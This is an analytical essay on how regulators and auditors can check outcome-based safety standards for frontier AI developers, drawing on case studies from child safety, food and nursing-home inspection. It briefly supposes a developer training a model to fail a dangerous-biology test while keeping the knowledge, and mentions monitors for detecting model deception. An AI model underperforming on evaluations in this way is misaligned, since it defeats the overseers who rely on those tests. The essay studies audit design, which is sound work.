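# Auditing outcome-based safety standards when developers outpace their regulator

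## What these standards ask for and what an audit can report

An outcome-based standard is a legal requirement that an organisation achieve a stated result by whatever method it chooses. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, trace the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make the walls of a house solid but left the means to them. American regulators have since used such standards for nuclear plants and pipelines, and Australian states have used them to protect children from abuse.

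Somebody then has to check whether the organisation achieved the result. This is easy enough with a wall, but harder when the harm is rare or has never happened, and harder still when the organisation understands its own work better than its inspectors do. Both difficulties arise with frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many of them have published their own policies for limiting severe risks, and lawmakers have begun to base statutes on those policies. How useful an outside audit of such a company could be depends first on how the regulator words the requirement.

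### One hazard, four kinds of rule

Plants beside a railway can catch fire or block a driver's view. Coglianese and Nash use this hazard to show how loosely or tightly a regulator can specify a result. The performance standards in the table come from them, and the other three wordings are invented for comparison.

| Kind of rule | Wording | What an auditor looks at | What a clean result leaves open |
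|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | Cut the strip beside the track every April and October and log the date. | The log, the machine, the dates | Whether a wet summer brought the plants back by July |
| Performance standard | Loose: plants must not become "a fire hazard or obstruct visibility". Tight: plants must stay at least three feet from the track. | The track itself, with judgement for the loose wording and a tape measure for the tight one | Under the tight wording, whether three feet is enough |
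| Management duty | Find the places where plants could cause harm, plan for them, carry out the plan, check that it works and correct it. | The plan, the training, the records of checks and of what changed after them | Whether the plan works; the auditor may never see a plant |
| Broad principle | Run the railway with due care for public safety. | Potentially everything, once the auditor has decided what due care means for plants | Whether another auditor would have drawn the line elsewhere |

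Outcome-based standards are also called performance standards. Coglianese and Nash distinguish between those that rely on measurement, such as a monitor on a smokestack, and those that rely on prediction, such as a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. This distinction is important for AI because a requirement that an AI system should not cause a catastrophe relies on prediction, since there is nothing comparable to smokestack emissions to measure.

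Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for and manage its own risks, and the inspector examines the planning. Principles-based regulation sets broad duties, though the term has no clear definition, according to Black (2010) in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*. Black distinguishes the rulebook from the practice. Britain's Financial Services Authority, a leading champion of principles before the 2008 financial crisis, still had several thousand pages of rules beneath them. In practice, the regulator and the firm repeatedly discuss what a duty such as acting with due care means in a given case, and the firm runs the risk that a court or regulator will later disagree with its reading. An auditor checking a firm against a principle must either join those discussions or rely on someone else's interpretation.

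### A standard for culture

Some laws go further and require a safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety in practice. One such law, in the Australian state of Victoria, sets 11 Child Safe Standards. They bind schools, hospitals, churches and sports clubs, as well as children's photographers and party entertainers, according to the Victorian Government's *About the Child Safe Standards*. Each standard states an outcome that organisations must achieve, as the Commission for Children and Young People's *The 11 Child Safe Standards* explains. Standard 2 reads: "Child safety and wellbeing is embedded in organisational leadership, governance and culture."

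Lawmakers had a reason to regulate something as intangible as culture. In guidance for early childhood services, the Victorian Government cites two public inquiries into child abuse. They found leaders who covered up complaints and institutions that put their reputation above children's safety, failings that a rule about locks or staff ratios would not have addressed.

The Commission for Children and Young People's *Standard 2* also adds six minimum requirements to the outcome, and these cover nearly every category in the table above. An organisation must make a public commitment to child safety and have a code of conduct, which are effectively detailed rules. It must have risk management strategies, which is a management duty. People at all levels must also champion and model a child safe culture, which is hard to classify as anything but a principle.

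The Social Services Regulator's *Child Safe Standards self-assessment evidence guide* (2024) divides evidence of compliance into a "documented approach" and "knowledge and actions". The organisation must show that staff and volunteers understand and use the systems it has documented. An assessor, which may well be the organisation itself, then rates each minimum requirement as met, partially met or not met. An organisation that takes a different approach may have to explain how it still achieves the outcome. In the guide's worked example, a code of conduct is rated "met" because it describes acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and because new staff receive it at induction. This is reasonable evidence that people have been told how to behave, but weaker evidence of their actual conduct.

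The Social Services Regulator has strong enforcement powers on paper. It can demand documents, inspect premises, issue improvement notices and go to court, and a company that ignores an improvement notice faces a maximum penalty of more than A$244,000. The regulator took over most of this work from the Commission for Children and Young People on 23 February 2026 (Social Services Regulator, 2026). In 2024–25, the last full year before the change, the Commission opened action over possible breaches with 140 organisations, 49 of them community sports clubs. It carried out 29 formal assessments, issued eight notices to comply and four official warnings, and made two onsite inspections (Commission for Children and Young People, *Annual report 2024–25*).

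The Commission carried out two inspections, compared with 29 assessments, which suggests that it judged culture mostly from documents and conversations. The common failings it reports are also rather concrete: no child safety policy, no complaints process, untrained staff, and a volunteer under police investigation who still had contact with children. A regulator can catch organisations that have done nothing about culture, but it is much less clear that it could tell a good culture from a poor one with good documentation.

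### Two meanings of "risk-based"

The Royal Commission that led to nationwide standards of this kind also recommended that regulators monitor them in a risk-based way, according to the public-administration school ANZSOG. This means directing inspection and enforcement to where the regulator judges the risk to be greatest. No regulator can check every rule in every firm, so regulators have to choose what to check, and they sometimes choose badly. *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a legal services regulator that reviewed its own habits and found that its staff spent most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside.

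*Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how risk-based regulation is supposed to work. The regulator sets its objectives and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It then estimates how likely each firm is to fail and how bad a failure would be, considering both the dangers inherent in the business and the quality of the firm's management. It turns these estimates into scores, which may be three traffic-light colours or, at the Financial Services Authority, fifteen categories. It then sends inspectors to the firms with high scores.

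Two features of this scoring matter for AI. Black and Baldwin warn that rare events yield no reliable probabilities, so a score that looks certain may be a guess. Good management also lowers the score, so the regulator visits firms that look well run less often. If it cannot tell whether a firm is well run, it may misjudge the firm and therefore visit it too often or too rarely.

The European Union's AI Act is also called "risk-based", but in a different sense. Legislators sorted uses of AI into classes, banning some and attaching heavier duties to others. These classes determine which rules apply to a product, but not whom to inspect.

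### What an audit is

Accountants reserve the word "audit" for checking financial statements and call similar work on other subjects an assurance engagement. The international standard for these engagements, reprinted as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), is a useful guide to what any audit needs. There must be criteria for measuring the subject. The practitioner must gather enough evidence of good enough quality and write a conclusion, which is meant to raise the confidence of intended users outside the organisation under examination. On the railway, the criterion might be the three feet, the evidence a set of measurements, and the user an insurer who has never seen the line.

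An audit can provide reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of being wrong to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of error, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the organisation's account is materially wrong. Readers can easily mistake a limited conclusion for a full endorsement.

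The practitioner may also measure the subject directly or check measurements that another party made. The distinction matters for frontier AI because much of the proposed auditing would rely on tests that the developer ran on its own model.

Under the same standard, if a practitioner cannot obtain enough assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must either decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. "Cannot tell" is therefore a proper audit result, and it may often be the correct one for a requirement about rare catastrophes. A legal regime that does not allow it will push auditors to say more than they know.

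Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels for AI audits. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, given what the auditor could see and how much the auditor had to take on the company's word. The lowest corresponds to the best practice in AI as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon, which would require more access to non-public information and scrutiny of the whole company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out material deception by the developer. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

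The auditor could be a civil servant or a private firm that the developer hires. It could also be an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to certify developers against outcomes the government sets. Another option is an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who has continuing access to the developer, much like an employee.

### Compliance and adequacy

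An AI auditor would most likely start from the developer's frontier safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies with such a framework by May 2025. These frameworks usually cover chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. A typical framework names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and lists the safeguards required once a model crosses a threshold. In regulatory terms, it is a management duty that the company has written for itself.

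A safety case covers one system, not the whole company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It has an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the argument no longer holds. The paper's example objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The method spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s led engineers in industries such as energy and transport to doubt that following design rules was enough. Critics say a safety case can give false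 comfort because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

An outsider can review a company's framework for compliance or for adequacy. A compliance review checks whether the company does what its own policy, a standard or a law requires. An adequacy review checks whether following the policy would keep risk acceptably low.

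Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test each model on 200 questions about dangerous biology before public release, and to withhold any model that answers more than 60% correctly. A new model scores 48%. Staff record the result, the responsible executive signs off, and the company releases the model. A compliance reviewer regrades the answers, reads the logs, interviews the staff and finds nothing wrong.

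An adequacy reviewer would ask whether a score on 200 written questions predicts what an amateur could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and whether the score would rise sharply once users connected the model to search tools. The reviewer would also notice that staff had used the model inside the company for three months before anyone ran the test. Brundage and colleagues stress that even a model that a company never releases can cause harm. The company could comply perfectly with its framework even if the framework were inadequate on any of these points.

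Reviews of compliance and adequacy need different criteria. The criteria for compliance are in the company's own document. For adequacy, someone has to specify, from outside that document, how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would show that the risk is below that level. This is difficult for a novel risk, meaning a hazard with no accident record and no agreed test. A developer can set out the reasoning in a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues say must justify the framework, including why a threshold isn't lower, as well as show that the developer followed it. But the developer still writes the safety case, and someone else has to judge it.

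The line between reviewing compliance and reviewing adequacy also depends on the wording. If a framework or law contains an outcome, such as a promise that "the safeguards are sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk", nobody can check compliance without judging adequacy. Homewood and colleagues discuss avoiding this problem by translating the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. This makes the reviewer's job manageable, but it turns the outcome back into something like a set of detailed rules and leaves open whether those were the right controls to list.

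### The capability gap

To judge adequacy, a reviewer must be able to follow the developer's reasoning and find flaws in it. The capability gap is the regulated party's lead over its overseer, and it has four parts, each of which can exist without the others. Expertise is the ability to understand the evidence, and information is access to it. Resources are the staff, money and computing power to test the evidence, and speed is the ability to finish the review before the facts change.

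In Victoria, the regulator mainly lacks information about the organisations it oversees. It knows far more about preventing child abuse than a suburban football club does, and has more staff and money, but only the club knows what goes on in its changing rooms. Legal powers to demand documents and enter premises are a sensible way to get that information.

A frontier AI developer may be ahead of its regulator on all four. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who carry out a safety framework and nearly everyone else, including the company's own board and senior managers. Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors partly because they doubt that the public should rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Legal powers of entry would still help, but inspectors would also need to know how to read a training log.

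Better staff and wider access do not by themselves solve the problem of speed. Brundage and colleagues expect that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that a finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. They would keep periodic, in-depth assessment for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and use continuous automated monitoring for the parts of the system that change quickly.

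## What regulatory theory says about when outcomes can be audited

A regulator can intervene when a firm plans its work, when it carries the work out, or when the results appear. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) builds a theory of regulatory choice on these three stages. Management standards apply to the first stage. Technology standards apply to the second and prescribe equipment or a method, like the detailed rule about cutting plants beside the railway. Performance standards apply to the third. Coglianese and Lazer asked which type of standard reaches a given goal at the lowest cost to firms and government. The answer is also useful to auditors, since much of the government's cost comes from checking.

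### How alike the firms are and how easily results can be measured

In their scheme, the choice depends on whether the regulator can cheaply measure the results that matter, or something closely correlated with them. It also depends on whether most firms work in similar ways and use technology that is fairly stable over time.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms differ, or technology keeps changing |
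|---|---|---|
| **Results easy to measure** | Technology or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Results hard to measure** | Technology standard | Management standard |

A regulator can measure some outcomes by calculating them. For example, it can work out how much carbon dioxide a plant emits from the fuel the plant burns, without a detector on every chimney. Nobody has a comparable formula for calculating the probability of catastrophe from an AI model's training budget or test scores.

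Frontier AI therefore belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, though it is an odd fit. Coglianese and Lazer had in mind rules covering thousands of very different sites, such as the 25,000 facilities under one American chemical safety standard. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they are more alike than a pharmaceutical plant and a sewage works. The changing technology, rather than differences between them, rules out a fixed method. With so few companies, an overseer could study each one closely. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources for each site, did not.

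### Why a clean record proves so little

An overseer might instead wait to see whether accidents happen. Suppose serious accidents occur independently, at a constant rate of *r* per developer per year. The chance of seeing none in *n* developer-years is then e^(−*rn*). If none occur, the 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 2.996/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*.

If five developers went ten years without an accident, they would have 50 developer-years between them, and the upper bound on their accident rate would be 6% a year. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 developer-years, or 600 years for the same five developers. Buhl and colleagues' work on safety cases gives an example objective of a yearly chance below one in ten million for a single system, which would take 30 million system-years to show.

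The formula also assumes a constant rate. A new model with new abilities can change that rate, so data from earlier years may be a poor guide to the current risk. Near misses would provide more data, but only if someone knew how often each kind turns into a disaster.

### The trouble with measuring something else

A regulator could instead set a performance standard for something it can measure now, such as a score on a test of dangerous knowledge. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) accepts that performance standards have advantages in theory but argues that they can work badly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance. He also notes that there is little empirical research on how well they work.

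The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes four problems with such standards. Flexible standards do not prevent conflict, and both environmental groups and businesses have sued over American emissions limits. They leave room for fraud, as when Volkswagen evaded such limits for seven years. Firms can also meet the letter of a standard in whatever way suits them best. And regulators can focus too narrowly on one goal. American rules once required medicine containers that children could not open, but many adults found them so difficult to use that they left them open.

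Teaching to the test is probably the most awkward of these for an AI auditor. Under the invented framework from the previous section, a developer must withhold any model that answers more than 60% of 200 biology questions correctly. The developer could train the model to fail those questions while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. An auditor who checked the score would correctly report a pass, even though a few rephrased requests would bring out the knowledge.

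Performance tests are still appropriate when an AI system does one well-defined job. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum see no reason to exempt an AI-assisted car brake from the ordinary test for brakes. They object to uniform tests for general-purpose models because people use these models for too many things, and developers change them too often, for a regulator to specify every result in advance.

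### Auditing the plan

Coglianese and Crum therefore favour management standards. These would require a developer to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, set up procedures to reduce the risks, and keep checking and correcting those procedures. The rules could also require adversarial testing, access for regulators to the records, and outside audits of the plan. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a reviewer of such a plan might have asked for more night-time testing of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They leave open how dangerous a system must be before the duty applies, how precisely the regulator should specify it, and how closely people must supervise the system.

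Research has linked management standards to less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses. This is encouraging, but in both fields researchers could measure the harm afterwards. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk would have to judge whether a developer's planning was good without such measurements.

Coglianese and Lazer explain why a firm might plan badly. A firm learns what it would gain or lose by carrying out a plan only after making it. Left alone, it will plan if it expects to gain more than planning costs, and act on the plan if doing so turns out to be profitable. Sometimes requiring firms to plan is enough. Massachusetts required firms to plan for using fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans, and about 80% of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of their projects anyway, presumably because many of the projects saved money. Coglianese and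 Lazer think firms more often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to act, in which case the regulator must enforce both.

Enforcing only the second step can discourage firms from taking the first. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a saving of $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the firm, before the cost of doing it. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

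A frontier developer faces a similar calculation when it tests for dangerous capabilities, if a bad result would oblige it to delay a release. It has other reasons to test, including its reputation and the convictions of its staff, but it still has an incentive to search less thoroughly. An auditor therefore has to judge how thoroughly the developer searched as well as how it responded to its findings.

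Coglianese and Lazer caution that the conditions that make it hard to set a method or measure a result may also make it hard for the government to tell what good management is. A regulator following their scheme can therefore end up choosing a management standard in situations where an outsider will struggle to audit one.

### The case for starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to frontier AI and recommends that policymakers start with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk to an acceptable level. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that policymakers urgently build up the regulator's expertise. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a system, and some regulators might work permanently in the companies' offices. Rules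 could replace principles as good practice emerges, though a few requirements, such as what developers must report about their models, could be rules from the start.

They are unusually clear about what this depends on. The table gives their seven assumptions, with the consequences for an auditor added.

| Assumption | Their main reason | Consequence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | New capabilities alter the risks | There is no settled list of hazards to check |
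| Many safety practices are immature | Testing for dangerous capabilities is far from a rigorous science | Common practice may not be good practice |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | They have leading researchers, full access to models and more money | Many of the best reviewers work for the companies under review |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Markets push them to underinvest in safety | The company's own account needs checking |
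| Regulators lack expertise and information | Much of the expertise is in industry | Access and outside help are essential |
| Regulators can judge practices better than they can write detailed rules | They have, or will soon have, some of the expertise, and can consult independent experts | If this is false, a review of adequacy means little |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | They are few and rich | They can also afford to dispute an adverse finding |

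Schuett and colleagues say that a regime with more rules might be better if any of these is wrong. They also concede that the gap between private incentives and the public interest could be an argument for either approach, because a company might exploit the freedom a principle gives it or game a detailed rule.

### Black's paradoxes

Financial regulators had long used principles before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2008) draws seven paradoxes from that experience and stresses that most of them could also arise under detailed rules.

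Two of the paradoxes concern meaning. A principle can be general on paper and precise in practice. For example, the rules of London's junior stock market did not say what share of a company's stock had to be available to the public, but the exchange worked on the basis of at least 10%. Plainly worded principles can also be unclear, because regulators surround them with guidance and speeches that firms search for hints. An outside auditor may not know how the regulator and firms interpret a principle in practice. The ethical paradox is that principles should encourage firms to ask what is right, but their uncertainty leads firms to treat a breach as another risk to manage.

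The compliance paradox is that firms free to choose how they comply can all end up complying in much the same way. Firms that do not know what the regulator will accept choose cautious approaches, and consultants sell them all similar systems. If frontier developers converged in this way on a weak test, it would look like an industry standard, and an auditor could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the test works.

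Enforcement is difficult because a regulator can enforce too much or too little. But principles have a great advantage for novel risks because they cover conduct nobody foresaw. Traders at Citigroup in London sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, disrupting several markets. They broke no specific rule, but the UK Financial Services Authority fined the bank £4 million and took its profit of almost £10 million for breaching two broad principles, on due care and on responsible organisation.

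If a regulator punishes every misjudgement, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. If it seldom punishes anyone, its principles lose their credibility. The regulator also needs political support, because a firm can always contest what a principle means. It is much easier to tell a firm that its fire doors are the wrong size than that its system of work is unsafe. An auditor who reports that a developer's safeguards are inadequate makes the second kind of claim.

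Black's internal management paradox is that principles give a firm's compliance staff more to decide, which strengthens a department that is already strong and overloads a weak one. In a PwC survey that Black cites, 30% of financial institutions said that their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant obstacle. An outside auditor depends on compliance staff for records and explanations. If they are overstretched, the auditor may receive a tidy file that nobody inside the firm has really examined.

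The last paradox is trust, which Black considers the hardest to resolve. Principles can help build trust between regulator and firm, but they work only if a good deal of trust already exists. This is a difficulty for auditing, which people usually want because they are unwilling to take a company's word. Schuett and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they assume that developers' incentives are misaligned yet call a collaborative relationship vital.

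Trust and deterrence can perhaps coexist if trust means only that a firm expects fair treatment when it discloses a problem. Black and Baldwin repeat an Australian lawyer's joke about two financial regulators, one that supervised intensively without formal enforcement and one that relied more on deterrence. Firms handed over information when the first asked for it, but called their lawyers when the second did. This is only an anecdote, but it is plausible that the threat of penalties makes firms less candid, and an AI regulator that needed both candour and penalties would have to manage that effect.

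### When every firm is high-risk

Even with a workable standard, a regulator has to decide where to look. Risk scores are only as accurate as inspectors' assessments of each firm's management, which can be too generous. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators checked and found their supervisors had routinely overrated firms' controls by about 30%. Such overrating steers inspectors away from firms that need a visit.

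Scoring firms one at a time can also miss dangers that they share. *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) describes how financial regulators before the 2008 crisis thought it was enough to watch the stability of individual banks, and did not recognise the risk in the connections between them. Black and Baldwin also note that some of the banks' products and risk models were too complex for the regulators to evaluate in depth. Frontier developers could also share a weakness. If they all relied on the same method for detecting deception in a model, for example, each would get a good score, but the method could fail for all of them at once.

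With only a handful of developers, all in the top category, the scores no longer help much in choosing whom to inspect, so the regulator should inspect them all. The only sorting still needed between companies is to decide which count as frontier developers and which can have the lighter treatment that Schuett and colleagues recommend for everyone else.

Risk scoring could still help within a company by directing attention to particular models, hazards, safeguards or moments, such as the weeks before staff first use a new model internally. Black and Baldwin refine this approach by also considering how much enforcement would reduce each risk. In their example of two imaginary firms, £5,000 of enforcement would cut Scatterco's risk from 90 units to 70, and Millco's from 80 to 20. A regulator that always went after the highest risk would choose Scatterco and achieve a third as much. An AI regulator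 might likewise examine the safeguard that a critical finding would improve most, even if another hazard looked worse.

Black and Baldwin concede that a regulator can seldom predict how much an intervention will reduce a rare and unusual risk, so these rankings would be matters of judgement. Baldwin and Black go further, arguing that deciding which risks to pursue always involves political and moral choices. An audit programme that spent most of its effort on biological weapons and little on loss of control over AI would reflect such a choice, and the people running it should say so openly.

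### Is judging easier than writing rules?

Auditing depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge a developer's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues call judging "significantly easier" but give only brief reasons.

The assumption is much more convincing for finding faults than for certifying that there are none. Suppose a developer says that its safeguards stop people from extracting instructions for a weapon. An auditor who finds a prompt that gets past them has shown that the claim is false, and does not need to know how to build a better safeguard. But if the auditor tries for two weeks and fails, the safeguards may be strong or the auditor may not be very good at attacking them.

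It is also only a comparison, and judging could be easier than writing rules but still too hard to do reliably. Returning to rules would not necessarily help in that case, since a regulator that cannot tell whether a safeguard works is unlikely to know which safeguard to prescribe. The main exceptions are blunt limits, such as the cap on computing power for training that Schuett and colleagues mention as an option under a rules-heavy regime. An auditor could check compliance with a cap without understanding the developer's safety methods, but the rule-writer would still have to work out where to set it.

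American food safety regulation offers some empirical evidence. From the late 1990s, meat and poultry plants had to identify the hazards in their processes, choose the points at which to control them, and keep records. Government inspectors were continuously present in every plant, which is more access than most AI auditors are likely to get. Yet Coglianese and Lazer, drawing on a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, report that inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan but didn't know enough about microbes to judge whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans.

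The department also reviewed 47 plants in depth, just under 1% of the total. It found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of those the plant's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. These reviews found serious design faults that routine inspection had left in place. A regulator with only a few developers to oversee could review every one this closely. But food scientists already knew a good deal about which microbes belonged in a plant's analysis, and nobody has an equally reliable list of hazards for a new AI model.

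The food rules' duty to plan may well have made food safer, even though nobody judged most of the plans. Salmonella became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, and illnesses from the main foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer warn that these figures do not control for other causes. Still, a management standard can be worth having even if audits of it deserve little confidence.

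How much confidence they deserve depends on how many bad firms the auditors catch. Let *d* be the share of firms that are deficient and *s* the share of deficient firms that an audit catches, and assume that sound firms always pass. The chance that a firm with a clean audit is deficient is then:

*d*(1 − *s*) / [*d*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *d*)]

If 30 of 100 firms are deficient and auditors catch 90% of those, 3 deficient firms pass alongside the 70 sound ones, so 3 of the 73 clean reports are wrong, or about 4%. If auditors catch only 30%, 21 deficient firms pass, and 21 of the 91 clean reports are wrong, or about 23%. In the second case, an insurer who put the chance of deficiency at 30% before the audit would learn very little from a clean report, which lowers that chance only to 23%.

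Hiring a second auditor helps only if the two make different mistakes. Two auditors who each independently catch 30% would lower the figure from 23% to about 17%. It would stay at 23% if both missed the same firms, perhaps because they learned the same tests from the same developers.

The 30% deficiency rate is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for frontier developers. The catch rate is more practical to measure. Researchers could plant faults in a model or a safety case and count how many the auditors found. This would be well worth doing, although it would probably overstate the catch rate, since researchers can only plant kinds of fault that somebody already understands.

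## Measurement studies: do inspectors agree, and can safety culture be measured?

One way to test auditors is to plant faults and count how many they catch. A simpler test is to send two auditors to the same site and see whether they agree, as researchers have done with nursing-home inspectors.

In *The Politics of Legalism*, Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995) found evidence that inspectors agree more often when they apply broad standards than when they apply precise rules. Australian nursing home inspectors applying 31 broad standards agreed closely, while American inspectors applying hundreds of precise rules often cited different faults in the same home. This surprised the researchers, who had begun by apologising to American officials for how vague the Australian standards were.

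The researchers knew of almost no comparable data on other kinds of regulatory inspectors. Studies of whether inspectors agree are expensive and disruptive, and agencies fear them because defence lawyers could use the results to argue that inspectors' judgements are arbitrary.

### How closely the inspectors agreed

Australia adopted its nursing-home standards in 1987, after a series of scandals and two parliamentary enquiries. Government, industry, unions and consumer groups negotiated the wording, and critics dismissed the result as "motherhood statements". One standard is that staff respect residents' dignity, and another is that the environment is homelike.

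Braithwaite and Braithwaite drew a sample of 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria, and only one refused to take part. While a government team of two or three inspectors visited each home, an experienced nurse also rated it, without discussing the standards with the team. The nurse and the team each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". They then compared their ratings, argued over the differences and could change their minds.

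The nurse and the team gave the same rating for homelike environment in 88% of homes before conferring and in 94% afterwards. The reliability coefficient for the total score across all 31 standards, where 1 means perfect consistency, rose from 0.93 to 0.96. About half of the disagreements arose because the two sides had collected different information, and the other half because they interpreted a standard differently.

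In the Australian figures, fewer than half of the ratings were "met" on 12 of the 31 standards, and the two sides agreed on failures as readily as on passes. Their agreement is therefore not explained by the chance agreement that occurs when nearly every home passes. If two inspectors each gave "met" ratings at random 90% of the time, both would say "met" in 81% of cases.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite contrast these results with three American studies in which two teams inspected the same homes.

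| American study | How the teams compared | Overlap in the faults they cited |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 1982 | State and federal teams, 20 homes, about a month apart | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 faults |
| New York, Massachusetts and Wisconsin, 1985 | State and independent teams in the homes at the same time | Both teams cited 58% of the faults |
| Tennessee, 1987 | Two teams from the same department, 21 homes, one day apart | The second team cited 25% of the rules that the first had cited |

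In Tennessee, the second team found twice as many faults as the first, even though the home had just had a day to fix problems.

The figures exaggerate the contrast between the countries because they measure different things. The American percentages count only the faults inspectors cited, while the Australian ones also count standards that both sides rated as met. Suppose two American teams each cite 20 out of 500 rules, and 4 of their citations are the same. Together they cite 36 different rules, and both cite 4 of those, or 11%. But they also agree that the home met the other 464, so they agree on 468 of the 500 rules, or almost 94%.

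Low overlap is still a serious problem for a home, because the enforcement it faces depends on which faults the inspectors happen to cite. Braithwaite and Braithwaite concede that all the samples were small, every study had design flaws, and their hypothesis may be wrong. They still think it is probably right, partly because they watched 103 inspections in the two countries and saw how inspectors reached their ratings.

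They also agreed with critics that inspectors in different Australian states probably rated homes differently. If so, the consistency may have depended on the raters having trained together. Two auditors from the same firm might agree on what a broad AI safety standard means but disagree with an auditor from another firm.

### Why more rules could produce less agreement

By 1986, American nursing homes faced more than 500 federal rules, and with state rules most inspectors had over a thousand to check, which was more than anyone could check properly. One inspector in the Midwest used about 10% of the state rules repeatedly and hardly ever used the rest. Inspectors also tended to find faults in their own field, such as nursing for nurses and drugs for pharmacists. One team thought a home's dietary problems were too serious to check in the time available, so it marked every dietary rule as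 "met" and left the subject to a dietician. Two weeks later, the dietician failed the home on many of those rules.

American inspectors usually decided first what was wrong with a home and then looked for rules to cite. They could cite one problem as three violations, one or none, depending on how hard they looked. The team leader then ticked "met" for the remaining rules without reading them. Long lists of rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion, although legislators had written them to reduce it.

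An Australian team could discuss all 31 standards one at a time. For each, it listed the good and bad points its members had seen and went back for more evidence when it had too little to decide. It also had to explain its ratings to the home's managers, which made it harder to tick a box without thinking.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite give four more reasons for the Australian consistency:

- **Few set procedures.** American managers learned what inspectors would count and prepared for it. If inspectors counted attendance at activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents.
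- **Subjective standards.** Two inspectors may never agree on what good food is, but they can agree on whether the residents like it.
- **Attention to residents.** Inspectors could settle an argument about what privacy means by asking the resident whose privacy was at stake.
- **No random sampling.** American inspectors spent hours choosing residents at random, then often cheated by adding people they had met on the way round. One team of four nurses spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy.

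These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them separately. Australian homes were also much smaller than American ones, and 93% of the Australian directors of nursing had attended a course on the standards. Either fact could account for some of the agreement.

Part of the lesson applies fairly easily to AI. If a reviewer translates a developer's safety framework into hundreds of specific controls, as Homewood and colleagues discuss, the review team may check the familiar ones and tick off the rest without really checking them. A short list of outcomes, with a rule that the whole team must discuss the evidence on each, would probably work better.

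An inspector can ask residents whether they like the food, but an AI auditor cannot interview the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened. The nearest substitute for residents is the developer's staff, who can describe how the company makes decisions but may know little more than the auditor about whether the resulting risk is acceptable.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Ratings can be consistent but wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare such ratings to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives everyone who uses it the same wrong measurement.

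They saw this danger in the Australian system. One standard required homes to help residents keep control of their money. To check this, inspectors asked a manager to explain the system, looked at some documents and asked residents and visitors about problems. Two inspectors who did this would usually agree. An inspector who fully audited the residents' accounts might have uncovered fraud, but would then have disagreed with a colleague who had not done the audit.

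The American system was more thorough in some areas. Its inspectors had to watch staff give out medicines, and they often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspectors did not do this on a first visit and so regularly missed such errors. The researchers preferred the Australian system overall but wanted Australia to adopt this American practice.

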